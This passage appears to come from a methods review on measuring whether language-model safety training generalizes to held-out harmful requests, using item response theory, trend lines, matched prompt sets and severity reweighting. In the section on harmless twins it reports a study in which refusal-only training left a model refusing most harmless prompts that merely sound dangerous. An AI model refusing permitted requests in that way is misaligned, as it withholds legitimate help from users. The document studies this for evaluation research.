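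A more direct way to measure difficulty is to train a second model on both kinds of request and compare its rates of harmful answers on the two sets. Suppose a model trained only on the in-distribution kind gives harmful answers to 15% of held-out requests, while one trained on both kinds gives them to 12%. If both models had the same amount and quality of training, at most 3 percentage points of the first model's rate are due to the lack of held-out examples in its training. The rest comes from requests that remain hard even for a model trained on similar ones.

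Kumar and colleagues' results with the original versions of their three models give a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. These versions kept their developers' safety training, which was presumably much broader than the study's own. After standard DPO, their harmful response rates were 5.1% to 6.7% on SORRY-Bench but at most 0.7% on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. This gap suggests that SORRY-Bench contains more requests that are difficult to refuse or only doubtfully harmful. The gap could also arise because the developers trained on requests more like those in the other two benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence than a purpose-built comparison would provide.

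### Difficulty from the target model's own answers

A baseline rate describes a whole test set, but matching requires a score for each prompt. *Self-Mined Hardness* scored each prompt by sampling 64 answers from the model it was about to train. Three automated judges labeled each answer, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers that at least two judges labeled harmful.

| Share of answers judged harmful | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
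|---|---|---|
| None of 64 | 2,607 prompts | 2,504 prompts |
| Some of 64 | 2,388 prompts | 2,488 prompts |
| All 64 | 5 prompts | 8 prompts |

Because this model already had some safety training, its scores vary much more from prompt to prompt than those of a model that answers almost everything. A researcher could use these scores to choose in-distribution and held-out requests of similar difficulty, as long as they were measured before the training under test. But if the existing safety training covered in-distribution requests better than held-out ones, the scores would already partly reflect a failure to generalize.

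The scores also barely distinguish among the easiest prompts. If none of 64 answers is harmful, the true rate is probably below 5%, but it could be 4% or 0.01%. About half the prompts fall into this group. A held-out set in which most of them have a true rate of 4% would be much harder than an in-distribution set in which most are near zero. More samples would help, but measuring the rarest failures would take a very large number of them.

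*Self-Mined Hardness* acknowledges that a prompt may score high because of one model's weakness rather than because the prompt is intrinsically hard. Telling the two apart requires answers from many models.

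## Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses many models' answers to separate a request's general difficulty from the weaknesses of particular models. Exam boards use it to compare candidates who took different versions of a test.

### The two-parameter model

In safety testing, language models take the place of candidates, requests take the place of exam questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The usual version gives each model an ability θ, and each request a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

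chance of a safe answer = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A test item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it safely. Its discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit a table of safe and unsafe answers.

| Request | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 2 |
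|---|---|---|---|
| A: *b* = 1, *a* = 2 | 12% safe | 50% safe | 88% safe |
| B: *b* = 1, *a* = 0.5 | 38% safe | 50% safe | 62% safe |
| C: *b* = 0, *a* = 2 | 50% safe | 88% safe | 98% safe |

Request C is easier than A for all three models. A and B have the same difficulty, but the model with θ = 2 answers A harmfully 12% of the time and B 38% of the time. If the in-distribution set contained only requests like A and the held-out set only requests like B, this model would show a 26-point gap even though the sets were matched on difficulty. Researchers therefore need to match on discrimination as well, or on the predicted chance of a harmful answer at the ability of the model they are testing.

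*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) already uses this method to study generalization outside safety, estimating each example's difficulty from the answers of many language models.

### Putting two test sets on one scale

The formula uses only the difference between θ and *b*, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change its result. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that multiplying every ability and difficulty by the same positive number doesn't change it either, if the discriminations are divided by that number. They fix the scale by convention, pulling the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

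This convention causes trouble if different models answered the two test sets. Suppose the average model in an older group answers a set of requests safely half the time, and the average model in a newer group answers them safely 88% of the time. If both groups have an average ability of 0 and every request has a discrimination of 2, the same requests get an estimated difficulty of 0 from the older group's answers and −1 from the newer group's.

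If the same models answer both sets, their abilities can link the sets' difficulty scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 capability benchmarks and 179 models on one scale this way. Only 1,324 scores were available, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but each included model had scores on at least four benchmarks, which provided enough overlap.

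If different models answered the two sets, the sets must share some requests. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses shared questions to compare languages. It assumes that a multiple-choice question is equally difficult in every translation, so it attributes any difference in a model's results between languages to ability.

Linking through shared models instead assumes that each model is equally able on both sets. This assumption is awkward in a study of generalization, because a model that generalizes poorly is less able on the held-out set.

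### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so each chat model got one ability estimate per benchmark. They then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain how these abilities vary together across the 134 chat models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

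| Factor | Benchmark | How the team scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | String matching |
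| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | String matching |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so it is reasonable to put the two benchmarks' requests on one difficulty scale. Both abilities correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. "Ability" on HarmBench is therefore partly a general readiness to refuse, and a request's difficulty is roughly how strict a model has to be to refuse it.

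Do-Not-Answer also consists of harmful requests, but it falls under a factor that is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a single difficulty number can't equate it with HarmBench. Suppose a request from each benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and a model has an ability of 1 on HarmBench and −1 on Do-Not-Answer. The model will answer the HarmBench request harmfully 12% of the time and the Do-Not-Answer request 88% of the time. A model with the opposite abilities will have these rates reversed. The two requests are equally hard on average, but the generalization gap measured with them would be 76 points for one model and −76 points for the other.

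Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem with 53 models. They took pairs of benchmarks and predicted individual answers using either one shared ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Separate abilities improved AUC by an average of only 0.012 for capability benchmarks that claim to test the same concept, compared with 0.032 for such safety benchmarks and 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks. A shared scale thus seems to fit safety tests less well than capability tests, though it fits refusal pairs better than the same-concept safety pairs.

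### Whether scoring explains the factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, by string matching, which looks for set phrases in an answer. They did not test whether this shared scoring method is why the two group together. Their main robustness check, which fitted several abilities to all the items at once, could not have tested this because it used the same scores.

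There is good reason to be suspicious, because all four refusal-strictness benchmarks used a language model as judge and none of the other four did. "Contextual harm" is also an odd description of AdvBench, whose requests are unusually overt. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks' model rankings were more similar if the benchmarks shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept. When they divided scoring formats only into language-model judges and everything else, sharing a concept no longer predicted similarity.

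Kumar and colleagues' results are weak evidence on the other side, because AdvBench's rank among their benchmarks varied from model to model even though they used the same judge for every model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, so someone could settle the question with fairly little work by rescoring the AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers with the HarmBench judge.

The number of factors is uncertain too. Some of the team's criteria favour two rather than three, and the team treats only the existence of at least two abilities as a robust finding. Its names for the factors summarise which benchmarks group together and are not validated descriptions.

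Even a single benchmark can measure several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* fitted statistical models to HarmBench results and compared how well they predicted answers they had not been fitted to, using log-loss, a measure of error. The best model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. Copyright was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the language model memorised it. But separating direct from contextual requests still improved predictions without the copyright items. Researchers who match on difficulty should probably do so within one form of request, and should leave copyright out.

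### How stable the estimates are

Educational tests often have thousands of candidates, while safety studies have at most a couple of hundred models and far more items. If a request happens to split a small group of models perfectly, so that every model above some ability level answers safely and every model below it answers harmfully, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by splitting their models into random halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. On average, the items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the team regularized the fit with prior distributions that make extreme values less likely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%, so the most discriminating items still look more discriminating than they are.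 The team doesn't report the same check for difficulty, which matters more for matching. As with the ImageNet replication, a researcher should match on estimates from one half of the models and check the match on the other half.

Noise in individual answers adds to the problem, because the team collected one answer per model and item. When it collected answers from some models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items.

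Requests that every model answers safely have no finite difficulty, so researchers usually drop them. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety items. If the in-distribution set has more such requests than the held-out set, dropping them removes part of the composition effect before the analysis starts. The remaining requests may match well, but they no longer represent the full sets, so researchers should report how many they dropped from each.

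### Adaptive testing

The other main application to safety is cheaper testing. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, studied six benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. Their adaptive test gives a model one item, updates the estimate of its ability, and then chooses the item that will be most informative at that estimate. The information in an item is:

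information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

*P* is the chance of a safe answer, so the best items are highly discriminating ones that the model has about an even chance of passing. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items ranked held-out models almost as the full benchmark did (correlation 0.91). On HarmBench, adaptive selection did no better than a random sample of the same size.

These savings make it practical to test many more models, but a short adaptive test is a poor way to measure a generalization gap. It chooses items whose difficulty is close to each model's ability, so a model's raw harmful response rate on the test is not a reliable estimate of its rate on the full set. A researcher would have to use the model's estimated ability to predict its rate on each full set.

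Spagliardi and colleagues also found that the method separates models with nearly perfect scores. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models answered more than 95% of requests safely, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These differences should be treated with caution, because near the top of the range a handful of answers can greatly change a model's estimated ability. Models that score 95.7% and 99.9% on 1,000 requests differ by only 42 harmful answers.

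### Difficulty that developers created

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their estimates are specific to the models they tested, not intrinsic properties of the requests. This is a serious problem for matching because almost all the models in these studies have had safety training, so the estimates partly reflect what developers trained them on.

Suppose every developer trains models to handle requests about explosives safely, but not requests about wildlife smuggling. With equal training on both topics, models would give harmful answers to 10% of the requests in each. Without training on smuggling, they give harmful answers to 40% of those requests, so smuggling gets a higher difficulty estimate under item response theory. To match that difficulty, a researcher picks explosives requests that models answer harmfully 40% of the time. A new model with the same gap in its training then gives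 harmful answers to about 40% of the requests in both sets. Its training seems to have generalized perfectly because the matching has hidden the 30-point increase caused by the lack of training on smuggling.

More data of the same kind would not help. If neglect lowers every model's ability on the held-out topic by the same amount δ, the formula gives:

σ(*a*((θ − δ) − *b*)) = σ(*a*(θ − (*b* + δ)))

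The left side describes a failure to generalize, and the right side describes harder requests. They predict exactly the same answers.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides direct evidence that safety data affects which requests are hard. The set of prompts a model failed on changed more when the safety data used in fine-tuning was changed than when training was repeated with the same data.

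A neglected topic is easier to detect if only some developers neglected it, because their models will do worse on it than equally able models from other developers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* looked for such differences by sorting models into three bands of ability and comparing developers within each band. OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar overall ability differed on 13 of the 398 HarmBench items.

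When the team estimated ability separately for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one of these differences remained. The others may have appeared only because the overall score mixed several abilities. But the narrower estimates may also have hidden real differences between developers. If a developer neglected cybercrime, its models will have low estimated ability on cybercrime, and their answers to those requests will look normal for that ability. Matching on difficulty can hide a generalization gap in the same way. If every developer neglected the topic, none of them can serve as a comparison.

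### Estimating difficulty without safety-trained models

One could estimate difficulty only from untuned models, whose answers depend much less on which topics developers covered. This would need new data, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only chat models. Untuned models also answer most harmful requests, so their answers vary little, which makes difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues face a similar problem with new capability benchmarks on which few models do well, and think they probably overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks. As with baseline rates, difficulty estimated from untuned models would also mainly reflect willingness and knowledge.

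A better but more expensive option is to estimate difficulty from a group of models trained equally on both kinds of request. The group would have to be fairly large. If a request's true harmful response rate is 20%, an estimate from 20 models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if the models fail independently.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the tasks themselves, so the ratings don't depend on a group of models. A language model uses 18 written rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above, to judge how much a task demands of abilities such as logical reasoning. The rubrics cover capabilities, though the team says others could extend them to safety. Such ratings would avoid the circularity, but they would have the same errors and biases as ratings of severity and ambiguity.

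### Comparing models with a trend line

Researchers can also use many models without estimating the difficulty of any single request. They plot each model's score on the in-distribution set against its score on the held-out set, fit a line, and see how far a new model lies from it. This distance is called effective robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) defines it as:

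effective robustness = actual held-out accuracy − held-out accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

The relationship between in-distribution and held-out accuracy is usually linear only after converting accuracies to log-odds. For safety, accuracy would be the share of harmful requests that a model answers safely. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the method to language models and notes that its main advantage is accounting for the fact that models that do better in distribution usually do better elsewhere too.

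Suppose that, on the fitted line, the odds of a harmful answer are three times as high on the held-out set as on the in-distribution set.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution harmful response rate | 5% | 20% |
| Predicted held-out rate | 13.6% | 42.9% |
| Actual held-out rate | 13.6% | 35% |
| Generalization gap | 8.6 points | 15 points |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +7.9 points |

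Method B has a larger gap than method A but generalizes better than the trend predicts. It is also far less safe on both sets, so researchers should always report the actual rates as well.

The meaning of a model's distance from the line depends on which models were used to fit the line. If those models were not trained on the in-distribution source, the line estimates the effect of the difference in content between the two sets. A model that was trained on that source might have a harmful response rate of 1% on the in-distribution set and 9% on the held-out set, where the line predicts 2.9%. About 2 points of the 8-point gap would then be due to content and about 6 to a failure to generalize. This estimate is still circular if the developers of the models used to fit the line neglected the held-out topic, because the line will include the effect of that neglect.

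If the comparison models were instead trained on the same source with standard methods, the distance shows only whether a new method generalizes better than those methods. It doesn't reveal failures that all of them share, because the line already includes those failures. A line fitted to both groups together would be useful for neither comparison. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for image classifiers trained on different data. Safety researchers who use released models often won't know which group a model belongs to, because developers rarely publish their safety data.

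Models' scores may also not follow a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found linear trends for many changes in data, but not all. Adversarial changes, in which someone alters inputs to cause errors, are a known exception, because models with ordinary training have almost no resistance to them, while models that use some specialised methods have a good deal. Held-out sets of jailbreaks could easily behave the same way, so researchers should check that the models' scores fall close to a line before they trust a prediction from it.

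## Test sets built to hold severity or intent fixed

The methods described so far measure or model differences between existing test sets. Researchers can avoid many of these differences by writing groups of requests that vary in only one property. *SameFact* (2026) applies this approach strictly, with 300 pairs that each contain a safe and an unsafe situation. Both situations in a pair have the same task, earlier observations and proposed action, and differ in exactly one safety-relevant fact. If a model responds differently to the two, the cause is either that fact or chance.

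Pairing requests also makes it easier to rule out chance. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 300 requests in one wording and 45 of 300 in another, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if they are the same 300 requests, and the model gives harmful answers to 40 in both wordings, 20 in only the first and 5 in only the second, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the difference is very probably real.

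### How OpenSafeIntent varies intent

OpenSafeIntent, which Uppaal and colleagues released in July 2026, keeps the task fixed and varies the intent. It contains 805 prompts in 115 groups. Each group has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version.

GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Both models independently summarised the tasks behind unsafe prompts from an existing dataset, leaving out operational details. They also labelled each task by domain of harm (such as fraud) and type of help requested (such as planning or troubleshooting). The team kept only the examples on which the two models agreed, then had GPT-5.4 invent tasks for combinations of domain and type that were still rare.

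GPT-5.4 next restated each task in neutral terms, so that a sinister or innocent-sounding summary would not bias all three versions. It then wrote the versions, with instructions to keep specificity and complexity the same. Its dual-use prompts were often too benign or too malicious, so Claude classified the intent of every prompt, GPT-5.4 rewrote the faulty ones one at a time, and the team discarded any group that still failed. Claude also checked that the prompts in each group matched in task, domain, type of help and specificity.

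Four people reviewed the groups. They agreed that every group covered a single topic, and they confirmed that the dual-use prompt was dual-use in 97.8% of their judgements. They did not rate specificity or complexity, so the claim that these stay constant depends on the instructions to GPT-5.4 and, for specificity, on Claude's check.

Specificity can have a large effect on refusals. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 120 risky requests, each written in four ways, with or without concrete context and with or without an explicit mention of the risk. It compared two prompts only when the model could correctly state the intent of both. Adding concrete context alone lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 points. The drop was only 6.4 points among pairs for which the model recovered every detail of the intent,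 so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even the smaller effect would seriously distort results if one version in each group were usually more specific than the others.

### What the tested models did

Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and reported both the share of safe answers and the share of groups in which a model was fully safe, meaning safe on all three versions. Models with the same share of safe answers can differ greatly on the second measure. For example, a model that fails on only the dual-use version of every group gives safe answers 67% of the time but is not fully safe on any group. A model that instead fails on all three versions of a third of the groups has the same share of safe answers but is fully safe on the other 67% of groups. Among the tested models, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar shares of safe answers, but GPT-5.4 was fully safe on more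 groups.

When intent is unclear, whether a model answers safely can depend on how the prompt is worded. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in 53% of groups and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. Some of this variation is probably chance, because most of the models ran at default settings, under which answers usually vary between runs. Either way, testing one wording per task gives a noisy measure of how a model handles ambiguous requests.

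Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers, and its errors varied with intent. The team compared its grades with those of four people on 120 answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, Claude's grades were on average 0.71 points too low for dual-use prompts, but only 0.08 points too low for benign and malicious prompts. Models were therefore probably less safe on dual-use prompts than the results suggest. Matching the prompts can't correct for this, because the grader's errors depend on the property that the prompts vary.

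GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also tested and came first and joint second on a score that combines safety and helpfulness. Both are strong models, which may explain their ranks, but the test is worth repeating with a different writer and grader.

### Splitting real requests by intent

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics, which they sorted by intent instead of rewriting. They wanted to compare refusal training with a method called safe-completion, which rewards each answer during reinforcement learning as follows:

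reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero no matter how helpful it is, and a safe partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal.

In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, safe-completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer but changed little on benign and malicious ones. Pooling the results would have hidden this difference between prompt types, and the size of the pooled improvement would have depended on the mix of prompts. For example, if a method improves safety by 9 points on dual-use prompts and not at all on others, the pooled improvement is 1.8 points when 20% of prompts are dual-use and 5.4 points when 60% are.

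The small overall change in safety on malicious prompts combined an improvement on hate with a slight drop on illicit activity.

The team also compared two released models and found the newer one, GPT-5 Thinking, safer than o3 by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Since the controlled comparison found no such gain on malicious prompts, much of that 10-point gain may come from other differences between the models. In a separate test, human reviewers judged 85% of o3's answers and 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's to be safe, but that test pooled all intents, so it does not show which kinds of prompts the newer model handled more safely.

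Comparing the intent groups with each other is riskier than comparing two models within one group, because the dual-use and malicious prompts come from different people and may differ in severity, topic and length. A researcher who split both an in-distribution and a held-out set by intent would have the same problem, although differences in intent would distort the gap between the two sets less.

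### The same request in a different form

Some researchers keep the request the same but change its form, most often by translating it. A full answer to either version should do about the same amount of harm, but the model may be less competent in one of them, as in Lemofouet and colleagues' Hausa test.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured this competence separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages, each with a link to a web page the model could fetch. They also asked the models to state the goal of each request in English. Four small open models could state the goal for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

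| Harmful answers after fetching the page | English | Those four languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 64.3% | 52.7% | −11.6 points |
| Four closed models | 46.5% | 60.7% | +14.2 points |

The same translations made the small models look safer and the closed models look less safe. In the four languages, the small models' refusals stayed near 25% of their answers, while unusable answers rose from about 8% to 22%. On requests they understood, excluding copyright requests, the harmful response rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. The figures in the table are not perfectly matched, because they cover only requests for which the model fetched the page, and the small models fetched it much more often in the four languages.

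*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that a model can represent the harm internally and still not refuse, so failures in low-resource languages may have causes other than misunderstanding.

Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, call an answer "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood, asked for clarification or wrote nonsense. Native speakers translated their prompts, which combine text with an image, into ten languages. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the English prompts and an average of 7.5% of the translated ones. The shares that were safe by accident were 5.0% and 47.8%. Leaving those answers out gives:

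English = 3.0/(100 − 5.0) = 3.2%

other languages = 7.5/(100 − 47.8) = 14.4%

The adjustment widens the gap from 4.5 points to about 11. It assumes that the model would have responded to the prompts it misunderstood as it did to the ones it understood, and it counts every unsafe answer as deliberate, which may be wrong. MiniCPM-2.6 answered 36.5% of the Hindi prompts unsafely, apparently because it tended to begin its Hindi answers with "yes".

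Translation can also change severity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages, using translations checked by native speakers. The team working on Cantonese judged answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid tests in that context.

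Other changes to a request's form have similar effects. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested three models on harmful instructions presented as images of text. Their rates of harmful answers rose by an average of 3.7 to 9.3 percentage points, although the meaning of the requests was unchanged.

### Harmful requests with harmless twins

Pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones shows whether a model rarely gives harmful responses only because it refuses nearly everything. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, September 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics, and tested it on 1,539 pairs. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement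 was malicious.

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more safe requests that sound dangerous. Refusal of harmful political requests rose from 9% to 85%, and the average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Refusal of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. With only the harmful requests, a reader could have mistaken this indiscriminate refusal for excellent generalization.

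In another experiment, the team added harmless twins to the training data.

| Test on held-out pairs | Refusal data only | With harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Difference | 59.0 points | 83.5 points |

A model that refused everything would score zero on the last row, which makes the difference a useful companion to the harmful response rate.

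These held-out pairs test new wording on the same topic, politics. They came from an earlier version of the team's prompt generator, which did not control prompt length. The team also built training data about religion but has not tested it. The three general benchmarks cover other topics, but the team did not match them to the political requests in severity or ambiguity. The team also measured refusals on the political set but unsafe content on the benchmarks, so the results don't measure a generalization gap.

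The study also shows how an in-distribution set can accidentally become too easy. In its simplest method, the model was asked once to refuse each harmful prompt, and the prompt was dropped if the model didn't refuse. This removed 19.9% of the prompts. These may have been the hardest ones, in which case a test set drawn after filtering would be easier than one drawn before it. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share removed to 0.2%.

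### What pairing cannot do

Pairing requests within a topic doesn't make different topics equally severe. In OpenSafeIntent, models were most consistently safe on hate and physical harm, and least so on hazardous substances and privacy. Every group had the same three intents, but a malicious request about privacy may still be milder, or harder to recognise, than one about weapons. Models were also more consistently safe when asked for plans and procedures than when asked for explanations or troubleshooting.

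Pairs can also differ in unintended ways. In López-Ávila and colleagues' published examples, the harmless prompts are questions and the harmful ones are instructions to argue for something, so a model could tell them apart by their form alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a similar problem in two image-and-text safety benchmarks. In both, the correct label depends only on the image, so a model could get every label right while ignoring the request.

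Prompts written by one language model may share a recognisable style, and filtering them with a second model removes requests whose intent is hard for it to classify, so the ambiguous prompts that remain may be tidier than real ones. OpenSafeIntent's reviewers judged that the prompts sounded human 92.8% of the time, but the test set contains only single messages, while real users can reveal their purpose over a long conversation.

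### A design that changes only the topic

A test of generalization across topics must do the reverse of OpenSafeIntent, changing the topic while keeping severity and ambiguity fixed. Suppose researchers train a model on requests about card fraud and hold out requests about wildlife smuggling. They could define three levels of severity, two of ambiguity (dual-use and malicious) and several types of help, then write the same number of requests for every combination in both topics. The same people should write about both topics, at similar length and specificity, and give each harmful request a harmless counterpart.

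Equating severity is the hardest part, because raters have to compare harms as different as stolen money and dead animals. They will need shared anchor requests and explicit rules for weighing different kinds of harm. Raters will inevitably see each request's topic, but they don't need to know which topic is held out. After the researchers have selected the requests, new raters should check that the two test sets match in severity.

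The researchers should also test whether their checks work. *Unimodal Shortcuts* points out that a control's negative results mean little unless someone has shown that the control can pass. Its positive control used 198 pairs with identical images and different requests, so only the request could determine the label. For their own positive control, the researchers could secretly replace some smuggling requests with more severe ones and see whether the raters notice. They should also check the model's competence by asking it harmless questions about both topics. Finally, they should use at least two judges. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges agreed almost perfectly on unnecessary refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356).

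If the researchers control the training, they can also swap the topics and train a second model on smuggling with fraud held out. Let *G* be the increase in the harmful response rate that comes from not training on a topic, and *D* the amount by which smuggling requests are harder than fraud requests:

gap when trained on fraud = *G* + *D*

gap when trained on smuggling = *G* − *D*

If the gaps are 12 and 4 points, *G* is 8 and *D* is 4. Averaging the gaps cancels the difference in difficulty even if the severity ratings were slightly wrong. The calculation assumes that the two effects add, which is doubtful when rates are close to zero. If training transfers better in one direction than the other, the average is still meaningful, but *D* will be wrong.

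One pair of topics is not enough to estimate the average *G*, however many requests it contains. If the true value of *G* varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the result from a single pair will typically be about 15 points from the overall average. Averaging over nine independent pairs reduces the standard error to 5 points.

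## Reweighting results to compare like with like

Writing matched test sets takes time and does not correct results that a team has already collected. If raters have scored the requests in two existing sets for difficulty and harm severity, researchers can instead reweight the results so that both sets have the same effective mix of the two. Demographers use this method to compare death rates in countries whose populations differ in age.

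### Standardizing by severity

The simplest version, called standardization, needs only the harmful response rate at each severity level and a single mix to apply to both sets. Suppose a safety-trained model gets these results:

| Severity | Share of in-distribution set | Harmful response rate | Share of held-out set | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
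| High | 20% | 2% | 50% | 3% |
| All requests | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% |

The raw generalization gap is zero, yet the model does worse on the held-out requests at every level of severity. The overall rates are equal only because half the held-out requests are highly severe, and the model rarely answers those harmfully. With the in-distribution mix, the held-out rate would be:

standardized held-out rate = 50% × 20% + 30% × 9% + 20% × 3% = 13.3%

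The adjusted gap is 5.1 points. A developer who saw only the raw rates would think the training had generalized perfectly.

Kumar and colleagues published enough data to standardize their results by category of harm, but not by severity. For each of twelve categories, they give its share of the training prompts, its share of the benchmark prompts, and the harmful response rate after training with standard DPO and with their own method, Staged-Competence. Staged-Competence works through the training examples in stages from easy to hard.

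| Harmful response rate | With the benchmarks' mix | With the training data's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Staged-Competence | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The adjustment lowers the rate for standard DPO and raises it for Staged-Competence, so the advantage of Staged-Competence shrinks from 16 points to about 13. The rise comes from a single category, prompts that are not clearly harmful, which make up 10.6% of the training data but only 4.4% of the benchmarks. Staged-Competence has a rate of 32.1% on these prompts and at most 18.7% on any other category. Without them, the adjustment lowers both rates, from 20.2% to 15.4% for standard DPO and from 4.4% to 3.3% for Staged-Competence. In this case, whether the test should include these doubtful prompts matters more than the weighting.

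The size of the adjustment also depends on how finely the prompts are grouped. For standard DPO, it was 3.3 points with two groups, thinly covered and well covered in training, and 2.4 points with the same prompts in twelve categories.

### Importance weights and their cost

Standardization is a special case of importance weighting, which gives each held-out request its own weight:

weight = (share of in-distribution requests with this severity and ambiguity) / (share of held-out requests with this severity and ambiguity)

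If the ratings are continuous, the weight is the ratio of the two sets' densities at that severity and ambiguity. In the example, which uses severity alone, the weights are 2.5 for low, 1 for medium and 0.4 for high. The adjusted rate is the total weight of the requests that received harmful answers divided by the total weight of all requests.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains that weighting converts results from one mix to another exactly when the outcome depends on the measured properties in the same way in both sets. Researchers run a generalization test to check whether this condition holds. If it did, the weighted held-out rate would equal the in-distribution rate, apart from chance, so the remaining 5.1-point gap is evidence that it doesn't.

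Weighting makes results less precise, because a few heavily weighted requests can dominate the average. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, traces to a 1965 work by Kish. If the held-out set has 500 requests, of which 100 are low, 150 medium and 250 high in severity, then:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 500² / (100 × 2.5² + 150 × 1² + 250 × 0.4²) = 307

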